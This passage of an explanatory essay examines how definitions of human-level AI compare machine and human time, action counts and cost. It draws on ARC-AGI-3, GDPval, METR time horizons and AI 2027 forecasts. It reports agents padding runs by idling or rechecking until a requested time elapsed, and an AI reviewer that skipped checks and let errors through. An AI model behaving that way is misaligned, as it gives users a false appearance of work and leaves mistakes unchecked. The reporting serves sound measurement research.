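Giving a system and a human contestant the same time limit doesn't show how much faster or slower the system is, because both may have finished well before the end. The limit doesn't fix the amount of computing either. If three copies of a system each work on one problem for a whole 4.5-hour session, they use 13.5 hours of running time while the contestant uses 4.5. The result also measures each side's performance at only one time limit. A student who couldn't solve the last problem in an afternoon might solve it in a week, and a machine might or might not improve as much with the same extra time.

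Contestants also have only 90 minutes per problem on average, so a gold medal is weak evidence that an AI could complete a research project that takes a mathematician a year.

### Counting actions instead of minutes

The ARC Prize Foundation, a research organisation that runs AI competitions, compares people and machines by the number of actions they take. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. Each game has several increasingly difficult levels, and nothing on the screen changes until the player acts.

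*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency in learning something new. It measures efficiency by the number of actions taken, which stands for resources such as time, computing, data and exposure to risk. Someone who understands a game needs fewer actions than someone who tries everything, and a count of actions means the same for a person and a machine. A machine's reasoning, tool use and internal retries don't count as actions.

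The score for each level is

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

where h is the human number of actions and a is the machine's. A machine that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The limit of 1.15 prevents a machine that finds a loophole in one level from making up for poor results elsewhere. The paper gives the maximum level score as 115 per cent, but the formula as printed squares the limit as well, which would allow 132 per cent.

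Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, and unfinished levels score zero. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level, and a machine completes the first four levels in 20, 40, 40 and 80 actions. Its level scores are 100, 25, 25 and 6.25 per cent, so its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 6.25) ÷ 15, or about 17 per cent. The machine's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, which is 67 per cent here. The final result is the average over all the games. Games can have more than five levels, since *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.

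To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For every level, it counted the actions of each person who finished and took the upper median, which is the third-best result if four or five people finished. As with METR's human times, people who failed don't affect the baseline. The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people completed each one. A typical person may not be able to complete them all.

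The people had about 20 minutes per game, with a strict cutoff at 30, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The machines had no comparable time limit, although the foundation stopped them after five times the human number of actions on a level. By then a level is worth at most 4 per cent, so the cutoff makes little difference to the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also points out that slow reasoning carries no penalty. A machine could get full marks however long it took to reason before each move.

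A machine can also be faster than a person while using more actions. Suppose a person completes a level with 100 actions in eight minutes, and a machine completes it with 200 actions in two. The machine has a speed ratio of 4 but a level score of only 25 per cent. Scoring by actions would make little sense for a clerk, whose employer cares about when the work is done, not the number of keystrokes. It makes more sense where each action is expensive or dangerous, as in a laboratory experiment. An action count is therefore a useful addition to a time-based definition but can't replace the time comparison.

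Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness (its word for a scaffold) and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models.

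If Astra completed every level with the standard harness and used the same proportion of extra actions on each, its score of 62.7 per cent would mean it took about 1.26 times as many actions as the human baseline. It could also have the same score if it failed to complete some of the later levels but was as efficient as people on the rest, so the total alone doesn't show which happened.

Before the launch, the foundation had seen a harness from Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent but leave it at 0 on another. Researchers had developed such harnesses with a few of the public games in mind, so a high score could reflect their understanding of the games as well as the model's. A harness that manages memory in any kind of task is easier to justify, since people also use their memory in the test. *ARC-AGI-3* counts the benchmark as beaten when a system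 matches human action efficiency on average across the private games. By that standard, Astra was almost exactly at human level with one harness and well below it with the other.

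## Setting the speed ratio

A definition that compares times must specify how fast the machine has to be relative to a person. In the general form, this is r, the minimum speed ratio. Setting r = 0 removes the speed requirement, and r = 1 requires the machine to work at least as fast as a person. A few definitions set r much higher, such as r = 30.

### No limit

Having no limit makes the most sense for work that only needs to succeed once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, discuss the fear that an AI might design something like a virus to wipe out humanity, and point out that the cost is irrelevant because the AI would only have to do it once. Speed matters slightly more than cost, since a machine that needs fifty years for the design gives people fifty years to notice. But a speed ratio can't express this, because there is no human time to compare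 against for a task that no human can do. A limit in calendar time, such as "within a year", would work better.

A speed limit may also make little difference to which systems qualify. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, guess that an AI system from early 2025 that succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks at human speed and cost would succeed on only about 45 to 50 per cent if it could take ten times as long. If they are right, lowering r from 1 to 0.1 would have changed few results at the time, because most failures were not due to a lack of time.

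### Parity

The main argument for r = 1 is that other people's plans depend on how long work takes. If a machine takes three weeks to write a report that an analyst writes in three days, it can't do the analyst's job, however good the report is.

Parity in working hours is stricter than parity in calendar time, though, because a machine can work without stopping. A person who starts a 40-hour task on Monday morning and works from nine to five finishes it on Friday afternoon, 104 hours later. A machine with a speed ratio of 0.4 needs 100 hours, so it finishes four hours earlier. Over a whole week, a machine that never stops needs a ratio of only 0.24 to match the output of someone who works 40 hours. A definition should therefore specify whether it counts working time or calendar time.

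### A large multiple

A much higher r suits questions about how AI would change the pace of events. A machine that works as fast as an engineer adds the equivalent of one engineer, but one that runs continuously at 30 times that speed can finish a 2,000-hour work year in under three days.

A high r also allows for measurement error, because a single baseliner's time can differ from a task's true human time by a factor of three or more. If the measured speed ratio on one task is 2, the true ratio could easily be below 1, but that is almost certainly not the case if the measured ratio is 30.

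However, if the standard for *human-level* AI were any r above 1, no human would qualify, because a person compared with themselves has a speed ratio of exactly 1. A tester worried about measurement error can time more people instead of raising the standard. Definitions with a large r are better understood as definitions of superhuman AI, and r = 1 is the natural default for human-level AI that has to take a person's place.

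### The slow researcher and the fast clerk

Two imaginary machines illustrate the uses and limits of the speed ratio r. One matches the best researcher in the world at everything but takes a hundred times as long. The other works a thousand times as fast as a person but is only as capable as a competent clerk.

The slow machine has a speed ratio of 0.01. It needs 33 days for a problem that takes the researcher eight hours, and almost 23 years for one that takes the researcher a working year. Yet 23 copies working on separate year-long problems would together solve about one per year, the same as the researcher. They would be no use in an epidemic, but they could be very valuable in a field where results are not urgent. Whether this machine is human-level depends on r, because it passes every task at r = 0.01 and none at r = 1.

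The choice of r hardly affects whether the fast clerk counts as human-level. It does a day's filing in 29 seconds, but it has no speed ratio on research problems because it never solves them. If half the tasks in D are clerical and half are research, it meets a 50 per cent requirement at any r up to 1,000, but fails an 80 per cent requirement however much time it is allowed.

Speed can sometimes make up for a lack of ability if the machine can guess answers and the guesses are quick to check. Suppose the clerk has a 1 in 500 chance of guessing the answer to a problem that takes the researcher eight hours, and each guess takes 29 seconds. It needs 500 guesses on average, which take about four hours. If a program can check the guesses instantly, the clerk is about twice as fast as the researcher. But if a person has to spend one minute checking each guess, the checking alone takes more than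 eight hours, so the researcher is faster.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, and a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The fast clerk isn't a speed superintelligence, because there is much that it can't do at any speed. The slow researcher could become one on fast enough hardware. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence also sets a speed threshold of r = 1, so a machine far smarter than any human would not qualify if it thought a hundred times more slowly.

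Dan Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed differently in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They score an AI system on ten cognitive abilities, including speed, each worth 10 per cent of the total. A very slow system could therefore score up to 90 per cent, and speed can add at most 10 points. This prevents the fast clerk from getting a high score. But the speed ability covers simple mental tasks, such as reacting or comparing things quickly, so a full score for speed doesn't show how long the system would take to write a market report.

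### The "superhuman coder"

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, part of the AI 2027 project, contains one of the few definitions with a stated speed ratio. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that an AI company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing budget. On average, each agent must do the coding tasks involved in AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. By this, Lifland and Jurkovic mean that "the tasks take them 30x less time", not that the agents write or think 30 times as fast.

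| Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Tasks take one-thirtieth of the time | A system that types quickly but needs many attempts |
| The comparison is with the best engineer | A system that is only faster than beginners |
| 30 agents per human research engineer | A single fast agent that the company can't afford to copy |
| The agents use 5 per cent of the computing budget | A system that leaves too little computing for experiments |
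| The tasks include every researcher's area of expertise | A system that is fast in one specialism |

The definition covers running experiments but not choosing which to run, so a system can qualify without having good ideas. The 5 per cent figure is roughly the share that, according to the forecast, AI companies will be spending on automated research by the time such a system exists.

Suppose a company has 200 research engineers and 100,000 AI chips. To have a superhuman coder, it must be able to run 6,000 agents on 5,000 chips, or 0.83 chips per agent. A company with the same number of chips but only 50 engineers would need to run 1,500 agents, with 3.3 chips each. If each agent needs two chips, the same system counts as a superhuman coder at the smaller company but not at the larger one. A definition that depends on the number of engineers makes sense for a forecast about one leading company,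 but comparing systems across companies requires the same amount of computing per agent.

The words "on average" don't specify how to calculate the average. An average of speed ratios can make a machine look fast even when it needs more time in total than humans do, as in the earlier example of four office tasks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recommends dividing one total time by the other, because a manager would want to know that ratio. The definition also doesn't state how reliable the machine must be, though Lifland and Jurkovic use 80 per cent in their forecasting model.

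The 30-fold speed and the 30-fold number of agents aren't interchangeable. Thirty people can't always finish a month's project in a day, because some steps have to wait for others. In a correction of December 2025, Lifland treats an agent with 30 times the speed as worth 30² = 900 agents at normal speed. With 30 such agents for every engineer, the definition requires the equivalent of 27,000 workers per engineer, instead of the 900 given by multiplying speed by number. The exponent of 2 is an assumption, but if extra speed is worth even slightly more than extra agents, the definition is much more demanding than it looks.

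In early 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data that agents were roughly five times as fast as humans on average. A sixfold increase would have brought the ratio to 30, but only relative to METR's baseliners. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* points out that METR's data show how long competent people take, not how long the best engineer at a leading AI company would take. If that engineer is twice as fast as a baseliner, agents were 2.5 times as fast as the engineer and needed a twelvefold increase to reach 30.

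### Measuring machine time

Checking a speed ratio requires a machine time, which depends on much more than the model. METR avoids this problem by not reporting machine times, but a definition with r above 0 needs them. It must therefore specify a particular system, including its host and setup, and the date of the test.

Machine time includes all the time from the instructions to the finished result, not just the time the model spends producing text. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's running time, its tool use and any setup the task requires, and includes failed runs and runs that hit a time limit.

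Adding hardware can increase a machine's speed only modestly. When Zeinali and colleagues ran the same model on eight graphics processors instead of one, tasks took 22 per cent less time but used 3.2 times the energy. With the same reduction, a machine that took 100 minutes on one processor to do a task that takes a person eight hours would take 78 minutes on eight, and its speed ratio would rise from 4.8 to 6.2. Extra processors can be more useful for running several copies, but the tester should then report the number of copies as well as the elapsed time.

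Waiting limits the ratio much more severely. Suppose a research task takes a person ten hours of work plus ten hours of waiting for a training run. A machine that does the work a hundred times as fast needs six minutes plus the same ten hours:

speed ratio = (work + waiting) ÷ (work ÷ speed-up + waiting) = 20 ÷ 10.1 ≈ 2

If waiting takes up half the human time on a task, even an infinitely fast machine that has to wait as long can't exceed a ratio of 2. It could reach 30 only on a task where waiting made up less than a thirtieth of the human time. A definition that requires a high ratio should therefore leave unavoidable waiting out of both times, or no machine could meet it on most experimental work. Waiting should still count if a better machine could avoid it by designing a shorter experiment.

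A time limit or a requested working time can also distort the result. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, removed the time limits and added an instruction to work for a given period, from one minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's reach recorded how long each run took. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

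Astra finished on time partly by padding its runs. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed and could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then idled until the time was up. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Fable also padded a run when asked to spend 75 seconds on a science question. It had the answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

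If a task takes a person five hours and an agent finishes it in ten minutes, the speed ratio is 30. If the user had asked for an hour's work and the agent sat idle for the other fifty minutes, the recorded ratio would be 5, and the agent would look six times slower because it followed an instruction.

Longer runs usually didn't produce better work. The longest time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, and Astra ran about 12 times as long. Its score improved on 23 per cent of tasks and stayed the same on 64 per cent. Extra time did help in some cases, such as a computer task on which Fable scored 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 per cent when asked to work for an hour. A tester who wants a speed ratio should still let the agent stop on its own, then check whether the result is good enough. When no time was requested, half of Astra's runs took ten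 minutes or less.

Agents' forecasts of how long they will take are too inaccurate to replace a timer. Astra's forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.9, and Sol's by a factor of 3.8. All three agents usually overestimated their time.

The human time may also be out of date if people now use AI for the task. In the data that Zeinali and colleagues used, experts with AI took about 23 per cent less time than experts without it, so a machine with a ratio of 10 against unaided experts would have a ratio of 7.7 against assisted ones. According to an AI judge, the open model GLM 5.2 equalled or beat the assisted experts' work only about half as often as the unaided experts' work. A definition should specify whether the people being compared with the machine may use AI, and if so, which AI, since otherwise the standard will rise with every new model.

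### Checking and redoing the work

A machine's result may be fast but wrong, and then someone has to find and fix the mistake. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can change the speed ratio. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other experts compared the machines' results with the professionals' without being told which was which.

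On a set of 220 tasks, the professionals reported needing 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, a speed ratio of 90. But this ratio compares finished human work with unchecked machine work, and experts preferred GPT-5's result only 39 per cent of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also calculated how long an expert would take with the machine's help. The expert asks the machine for a result, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand:

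speed ratio = H ÷ (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

H is the human time, M the machine time, R the time the expert needs to review the result, and w the share of results that are good enough. Review took 109 minutes on average, so for GPT-5 the total time, M + R + (1 − w) × H, is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The speed ratio is H divided by this total, 404 ÷ 360, or 1.12.

If the expert can keep asking for new results until one is good enough, the average time is (M + R) ÷ w, which is 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes. That raises the ratio to 1.39. The table gives all three ratios for four OpenAI models of 2024 and 2025:

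| Model | Results preferred to the expert's | Machine alone | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest model but the least useful. It took little more than a minute per task, yet an expert would have finished sooner without it. One attempt saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28 per cent here. Above that threshold, improving the quality of the work raises the ratio far more than speeding it up. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, its ratio with one attempt would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14, but if its results had been good enough 80 per cent of the time, the ratio would have been 2.1.

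Even if every result were acceptable, the time experts spend checking would limit the speed ratio. Lijo calculates that with 109 minutes of checking per result, the ratio can't exceed 404 ÷ 113.5, or 3.56. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster", which is true of the machine's own time but not of a process in which experts check everything.

The ratio of 1.12 is probably too low for GPT-5, because the formula assumes that the expert starts again whenever the machine's work isn't better than a professional's, even if it's usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing results, and only about 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that share of the 61 per cent, the total would be 185 minutes and the ratio 2.2. The true ratio might be lower, since repairing "acceptable but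 subpar" work takes time too.

The comparison is also uneven because Patwardhan and colleagues count the time to review the machine's work but not the professional's. If both need a 109-minute review, the human route takes 513 minutes. The machine route takes 113.5 minutes, plus another 513 in the 61 per cent of cases where a person has to redo the task, which comes to 426 minutes on average. GPT-5's ratio then rises to 1.2, and a perfect machine's to 4.5. A comparison between a machine and an employee should count review on both sides or on neither.

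Human times for GDPval are also less certain than METR's, because the professionals reported their own times and reviewers then corrected obvious errors. Another table in the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, not 6.7 hours (404 minutes). The longer time would make GPT-5's ratio with one attempt 1.24. The ratio changes little because the expert still has to redo most of the tasks, whatever their length.

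### Mistakes that nobody catches

These calculations assume that the expert's review catches every mistake. When it doesn't, the measured speed ratio goes up and the quality goes down. Lijo, an independent researcher, imagines two analysts who use the same AI draft for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One finds and corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, a speed ratio of 2.6. The other doesn't check the draft and finishes in 6 minutes, a ratio of 15, but has not done the same task because the wrong figures are still in the brief.

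A study of management consultants, which Lijo reanalyses, found the same trade-off with real people. On a task that researchers chose because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. The AI group was 1.4 times as fast per answer, but its higher error rate cancelled nearly all of that advantage. The average time divided by the share of right answers was 44.6 minutes per right answer without AI and 43.7 with it.

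Lijo also calculates how long a wrong answer can take to correct before the AI stops saving time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred tasks, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes, to correct. A client who acted on a wrong answer would probably lose far more than that.

Better machines should need less checking, but the saving may be gradual. In Lijo's mathematical model of a sensible worker, each tenfold fall in the machine's error rate reduces checking time by the same amount, as long as mistakes are serious enough to be worth looking for. If finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, the worker saves about 11.5 minutes when the error rate falls from 50 to 5 per cent, and another 11.5 when it falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

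An AI reviewer could do the checking faster, but the one Lijo tested didn't follow the model. It checked either everything or nothing in 96 per cent of its reviews. When given a draft error rate of 3 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When given the true rate, it let no errors through. This small experiment with a single AI model provides little evidence about people, but it shows that an automated process can look faster because the reviewer relies too much on the machine. A tester should therefore audit the finished work on both sides before calculating a ratio.

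### A price limit instead of a speed limit

Some definitions limit the machine's cost instead of its time. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead describes a world in which, for any human who can do any job, a computer program can do the same job "for $25/hr or less". The Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation that has since collapsed, would have counted AGI as developed if AI's effects were as profound as in that world.

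An hourly price for AI is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the hour is the machine's running time or the time a human would need for the job. If a program costs $25 for each hour it runs and takes ten hours to do a one-hour human job, the job costs $250. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this ambiguity by setting the limit at $25 per hour "per human equivalent", so a job that takes a human one hour can cost at most $25, however long the machine takes. They considered this the hardest of their ten conditions for transformative AGI, and gave it only a 16 per cent probability of being met by 2043 if the earlier conditions were met. They would not count a superhuman AI as transformative AGI if it cost too much.

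Open Philanthropy, a research and grant-making foundation, set a relative price limit in the definition for its contest, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". The survey definition of HLMI, under which machines work "more cheaply than human workers", is also relative. Relative and fixed limits can give different results. A machine that replaces a $100-an-hour lawyer for $40 an hour passes the relative limit but fails the fixed one, while a machine that replaces a $15-an-hour clerk for $20 an hour does the opposite. A relative limit is better for predicting whether employers will switch, because they compare the machine's cost with the wages they pay. The word "quickly" in Open Philanthropy's definition refers to how fast people can train the AI, not how fast it works.

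A price limit can also give a different result from a speed limit. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours at $50 an hour, so it costs $400. A fixed limit of $25 per human hour allows $200.

| Machine | Time | Price | At least as fast as the person | No more expensive than the person | At most $25 per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | $4,000 | pass | fail | fail |
| B | 80 hours | $40 | fail | pass | pass |
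| C | 4 hours | $300 | pass | pass | fail |

Machine B could translate an archive, where nobody is waiting for any particular page. Machine A could be worth its price in an emergency, such as an outage of a hospital's computer system. Neither could replace an ordinary employee, because a replacement would have to meet the employee's deadlines and cost no more than the employee's salary. A definition meant for the labour market therefore needs limits on both time and cost.

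The two limits rarely disagree while people still do most of the work, but they can when a machine works alone. In GDPval, GPT-5 alone was 474 times as cheap as a professional, but only 1.18 times as cheap once an expert had reviewed the results and redone the bad ones. Each task then cost $307 on average, of which less than a dollar was for GPT-5 and the rest was for the expert's time, so saving time and saving money were nearly the same thing.

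A machine can become much cheaper without becoming much faster. In one set of price trends that Lifland and Jurkovic examined, the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell about 300-fold while speed rose only about 3.5-fold. If that pattern continued, machine B would become 300 times cheaper but still need 23 hours for the eight-hour job. When progress lets a model do the same task with less text, both time and cost fall. Lifland and Jurkovic expect this kind of progress to matter more for automated coding.

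## Using the definition in a forecast

A forecast of human-level AI depends on how the term is defined and how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve. Two people who expect the same progress can predict dates years apart if one requires longer tasks or a higher success rate.

For definitions that use a time horizon, this effect is easy to calculate, because horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If a change to the definition makes the required horizon k times as long, machines need log2 k more doublings to meet it:

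delay = log2 k × doubling time

An eightfold increase, for example, takes three doublings, which is 12 months if horizons double every 4 months and 21 months if they double every 7.

### How fast do horizons double?

Estimates differ by more than a factor of two, depending on which models and tasks the fit includes. METR published five of the six estimates below in January 2026, when it enlarged its task set. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) calculates the other from METR's data.

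| Models in the fit | Task set | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days |
| 2023 to April 2026 (Malo and colleagues) | Enlarged | 129 days |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days |

The 196-day estimate is commonly given as "7 months", although it is closer to six and a half. Enlarging the task set cut the estimated doubling time for the trend since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because it changed the horizons of models already in the data. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. The 89-day estimate is based on at most 11 leading models, and METR gives no interval for it.

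Several 2026 estimates of the doubling time are close to 4 months. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 respectively. Both estimates are judgments about the present rate, informed by METR's fits. Lifland gives slightly more weight to a return towards the older, slower trend.

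The choice of doubling time matters even for a short extrapolation. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires 3.4 doublings, which would take about 10 months if each doubling takes 89 days, or about 22 months if each takes 196 days.

When ErnestScribbler reanalysed the trend to allow for errors in human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But the reanalysis couldn't test whether the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, which could change the trend. In January, only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimates for long tasks would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

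The doubling time also doesn't have to stay constant. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but this doesn't show that the trend will continue. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If horizons also grew twice as fast, a 4-month doubling time would become 2 months. Whether they would is very uncertain, because the estimate comes from one company's benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

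### Converting definitions into months

The table applies the formula to some of the choices in a definition.

| Change to the definition | Factor k | Doublings | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long tasks to week-long tasks | 5 | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Month-long tasks to year-long tasks | 12 | 3.6 | 14 months | 25 months |
| 50 per cent success to 80 per cent | 4 to 10 | 2 to 3.3 | 8 to 13 months | 14 to 23 months |
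| Contractors' time to maintainers' time | 5 to 18 | 2.3 to 4.2 | 9 to 17 months | 16 to 29 months |

The last row uses METR's small comparison of contractors with the maintainers of its own code. If contractors take five times as long, a task that takes a maintainer eight hours is a 40-hour task on METR's scale. A forecaster who reads "eight hours" as a maintainer's time therefore has to wait for a 40-hour horizon, or a 144-hour horizon if contractors take 18 times as long.

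That calculation assumes the factor is the same for tasks of every length. If contractors instead need a fixed hour and a quarter to learn the code, the maintainer's eight-hour task would take them nine and a quarter hours, and the delay would be less than one month at the faster rate. The estimate of 9 to 29 months is therefore probably too high for long tasks.

If several changes apply at once, their factors multiply and their delays add. Requiring 80 per cent success on a maintainer's eight-hour tasks would delay the date by 17 to 30 months at 4 months per doubling, provided the two factors are independent. Other choices bring the date forward. For example, using the arithmetic mean for METR's human times would lengthen horizons by about 25 per cent, which makes the date a third of a doubling time earlier.

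The formula also assumes that every doubling of task length is equally hard, which isn't true in METR's data between 2 and 30 minutes. It helps little with the occupational tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, where success hardly fell as tasks got longer. It also can't convert a change in p or r, so raising the required speed ratio from 1 to 30 would require a separate forecast of how fast machines work.

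### From a working day to a working year

As part of a study of whether companies will start building software that they now buy, Malo and colleagues extend METR's trend to tasks that take a skilled person a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). They fit a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' horizons, leaving out any horizon above METR's 16-hour limit.

At 50 per cent success, the line for models since 2023 reaches a working week around December 2026, and the line for models since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. These are the dates for longer tasks:

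| Success rate and models in the fit | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent, since 2023 | September 2027 | late 2028 |
| 50 per cent, since 2019 | November 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 80 per cent, since 2023 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| 80 per cent, since 2019 | August 2030 | August 2032 |

The two approximate dates follow from the slopes of the lines. "AI that can do tasks that take people a year" could arrive between late 2028 and August 2032, depending only on the success rate and the starting year of the fit.

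The forecast dates also depend on the starting point. The faster line passes through roughly 11 hours in April 2026, but the longest horizon in METR's data for that month is 17.4 hours. Starting the line at 17.4 hours would make every date on it about three months earlier, but this requires trusting a figure above METR's limit.

Malo and colleagues call their dates an extrapolation, not a forecast. Their interval for the working month, April 2027 to February 2028, reflects only the choice of models in the fit, not uncertainty about the tasks. The data end with models released in April 2026. Success on a test task also doesn't show that anyone could deploy and maintain the resulting software.

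In a test on past data, a trend line fitted to the horizons of leading models released before coding agents appeared in February 2025 underestimated the horizons of all eight later models, typically by a factor of 3.6, or nearly two doublings. The next error may not be in the same direction.

Evidence from real work suggests that it may not be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that their real tasks are messier and the horizons shorter. At 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, so the finding may not hold for every leading company.

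Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts the opposite extreme for a narrower set of tasks, software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. It expects AI to have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on these tasks by the end of 2026, but a 90 per cent horizon of only hours or days. If the two horizons were ten years and ten hours, they would be 11 doublings apart, so the choice of success rate would shift the forecast by almost four years at 4 months per doubling. These predictions and Naam's findings could both be right, because they concern different tasks.

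### How long a horizon counts as human-level?

Ngo's scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* ends at one year. In 2023, he guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. Starting from one second that year, t would reach a working year (7.2 million seconds) in about 2033. Ngo said he could probably be convinced to halve or double that interval, which would change the date to about 2028 or 2044.

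Kokotajlo replied that growth would start slowly and then accelerate. He expected systems that had mastered 2,000-second tasks (about 33 minutes) to generalise quickly to much longer ones, and to automate so much AI research that 10,000-second tasks would follow in less than a year. METR's horizons passed 33 minutes long ago, but that doesn't test his prediction, because they are based on completing half of a set of mostly software tasks, and he meant systems that could do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of that length.

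The AI Futures Project now forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the 80 per cent horizon he thought this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant 4 months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. Together with faster doublings and new data, it moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

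Lifland requires a horizon of 125 years. In a comment published by the AI Futures Project, he measured the effect of this choice by changing Kokotajlo's settings in their shared model to his own, one at a time. Using his doubling time moved the forecast date from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 then moved it to December 2029.

A constant 4.5 months per doubling would have made the second step 31 months instead of 14. The model's step is shorter because doublings can speed up. This reflects an argument that Thomas Kwa of METR considers good. A fully general system could do anything people can do, however long it takes them, so its horizon would be infinite. A horizon can only become infinite in a finite time if each doubling takes less time than the last.

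Suppose a machine starts with a 16-hour horizon and its first doubling takes 4 months. The table shows how long it needs to reach each horizon if each later doubling takes the same time as the one before, 10 per cent less, or 10 per cent more.

| Required horizon | 10 per cent less each time | Constant | 10 per cent more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 12 months | 14 months | 15 months |
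| 1 working year | 21 months | 28 months | 38 months |
| 125 working years | 31 months | 56 months | 111 months |
| Infinite | 40 months | never | never |

The assumption hardly affects the wait for a month-long horizon, but it changes the wait for a 125-year horizon from two and a half years to more than nine. According to Kwa, the corresponding setting in the AI Futures model can move the predicted date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for choosing that setting.

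The argument for an infinite horizon also needs a qualification, because a system that exactly matched METR's baseliners would have the same finite 50 per cent horizon as they do. "Infinite" makes sense only if the standard is human reliability, so that there is no task length at which the machine's success rate falls below that of humans.

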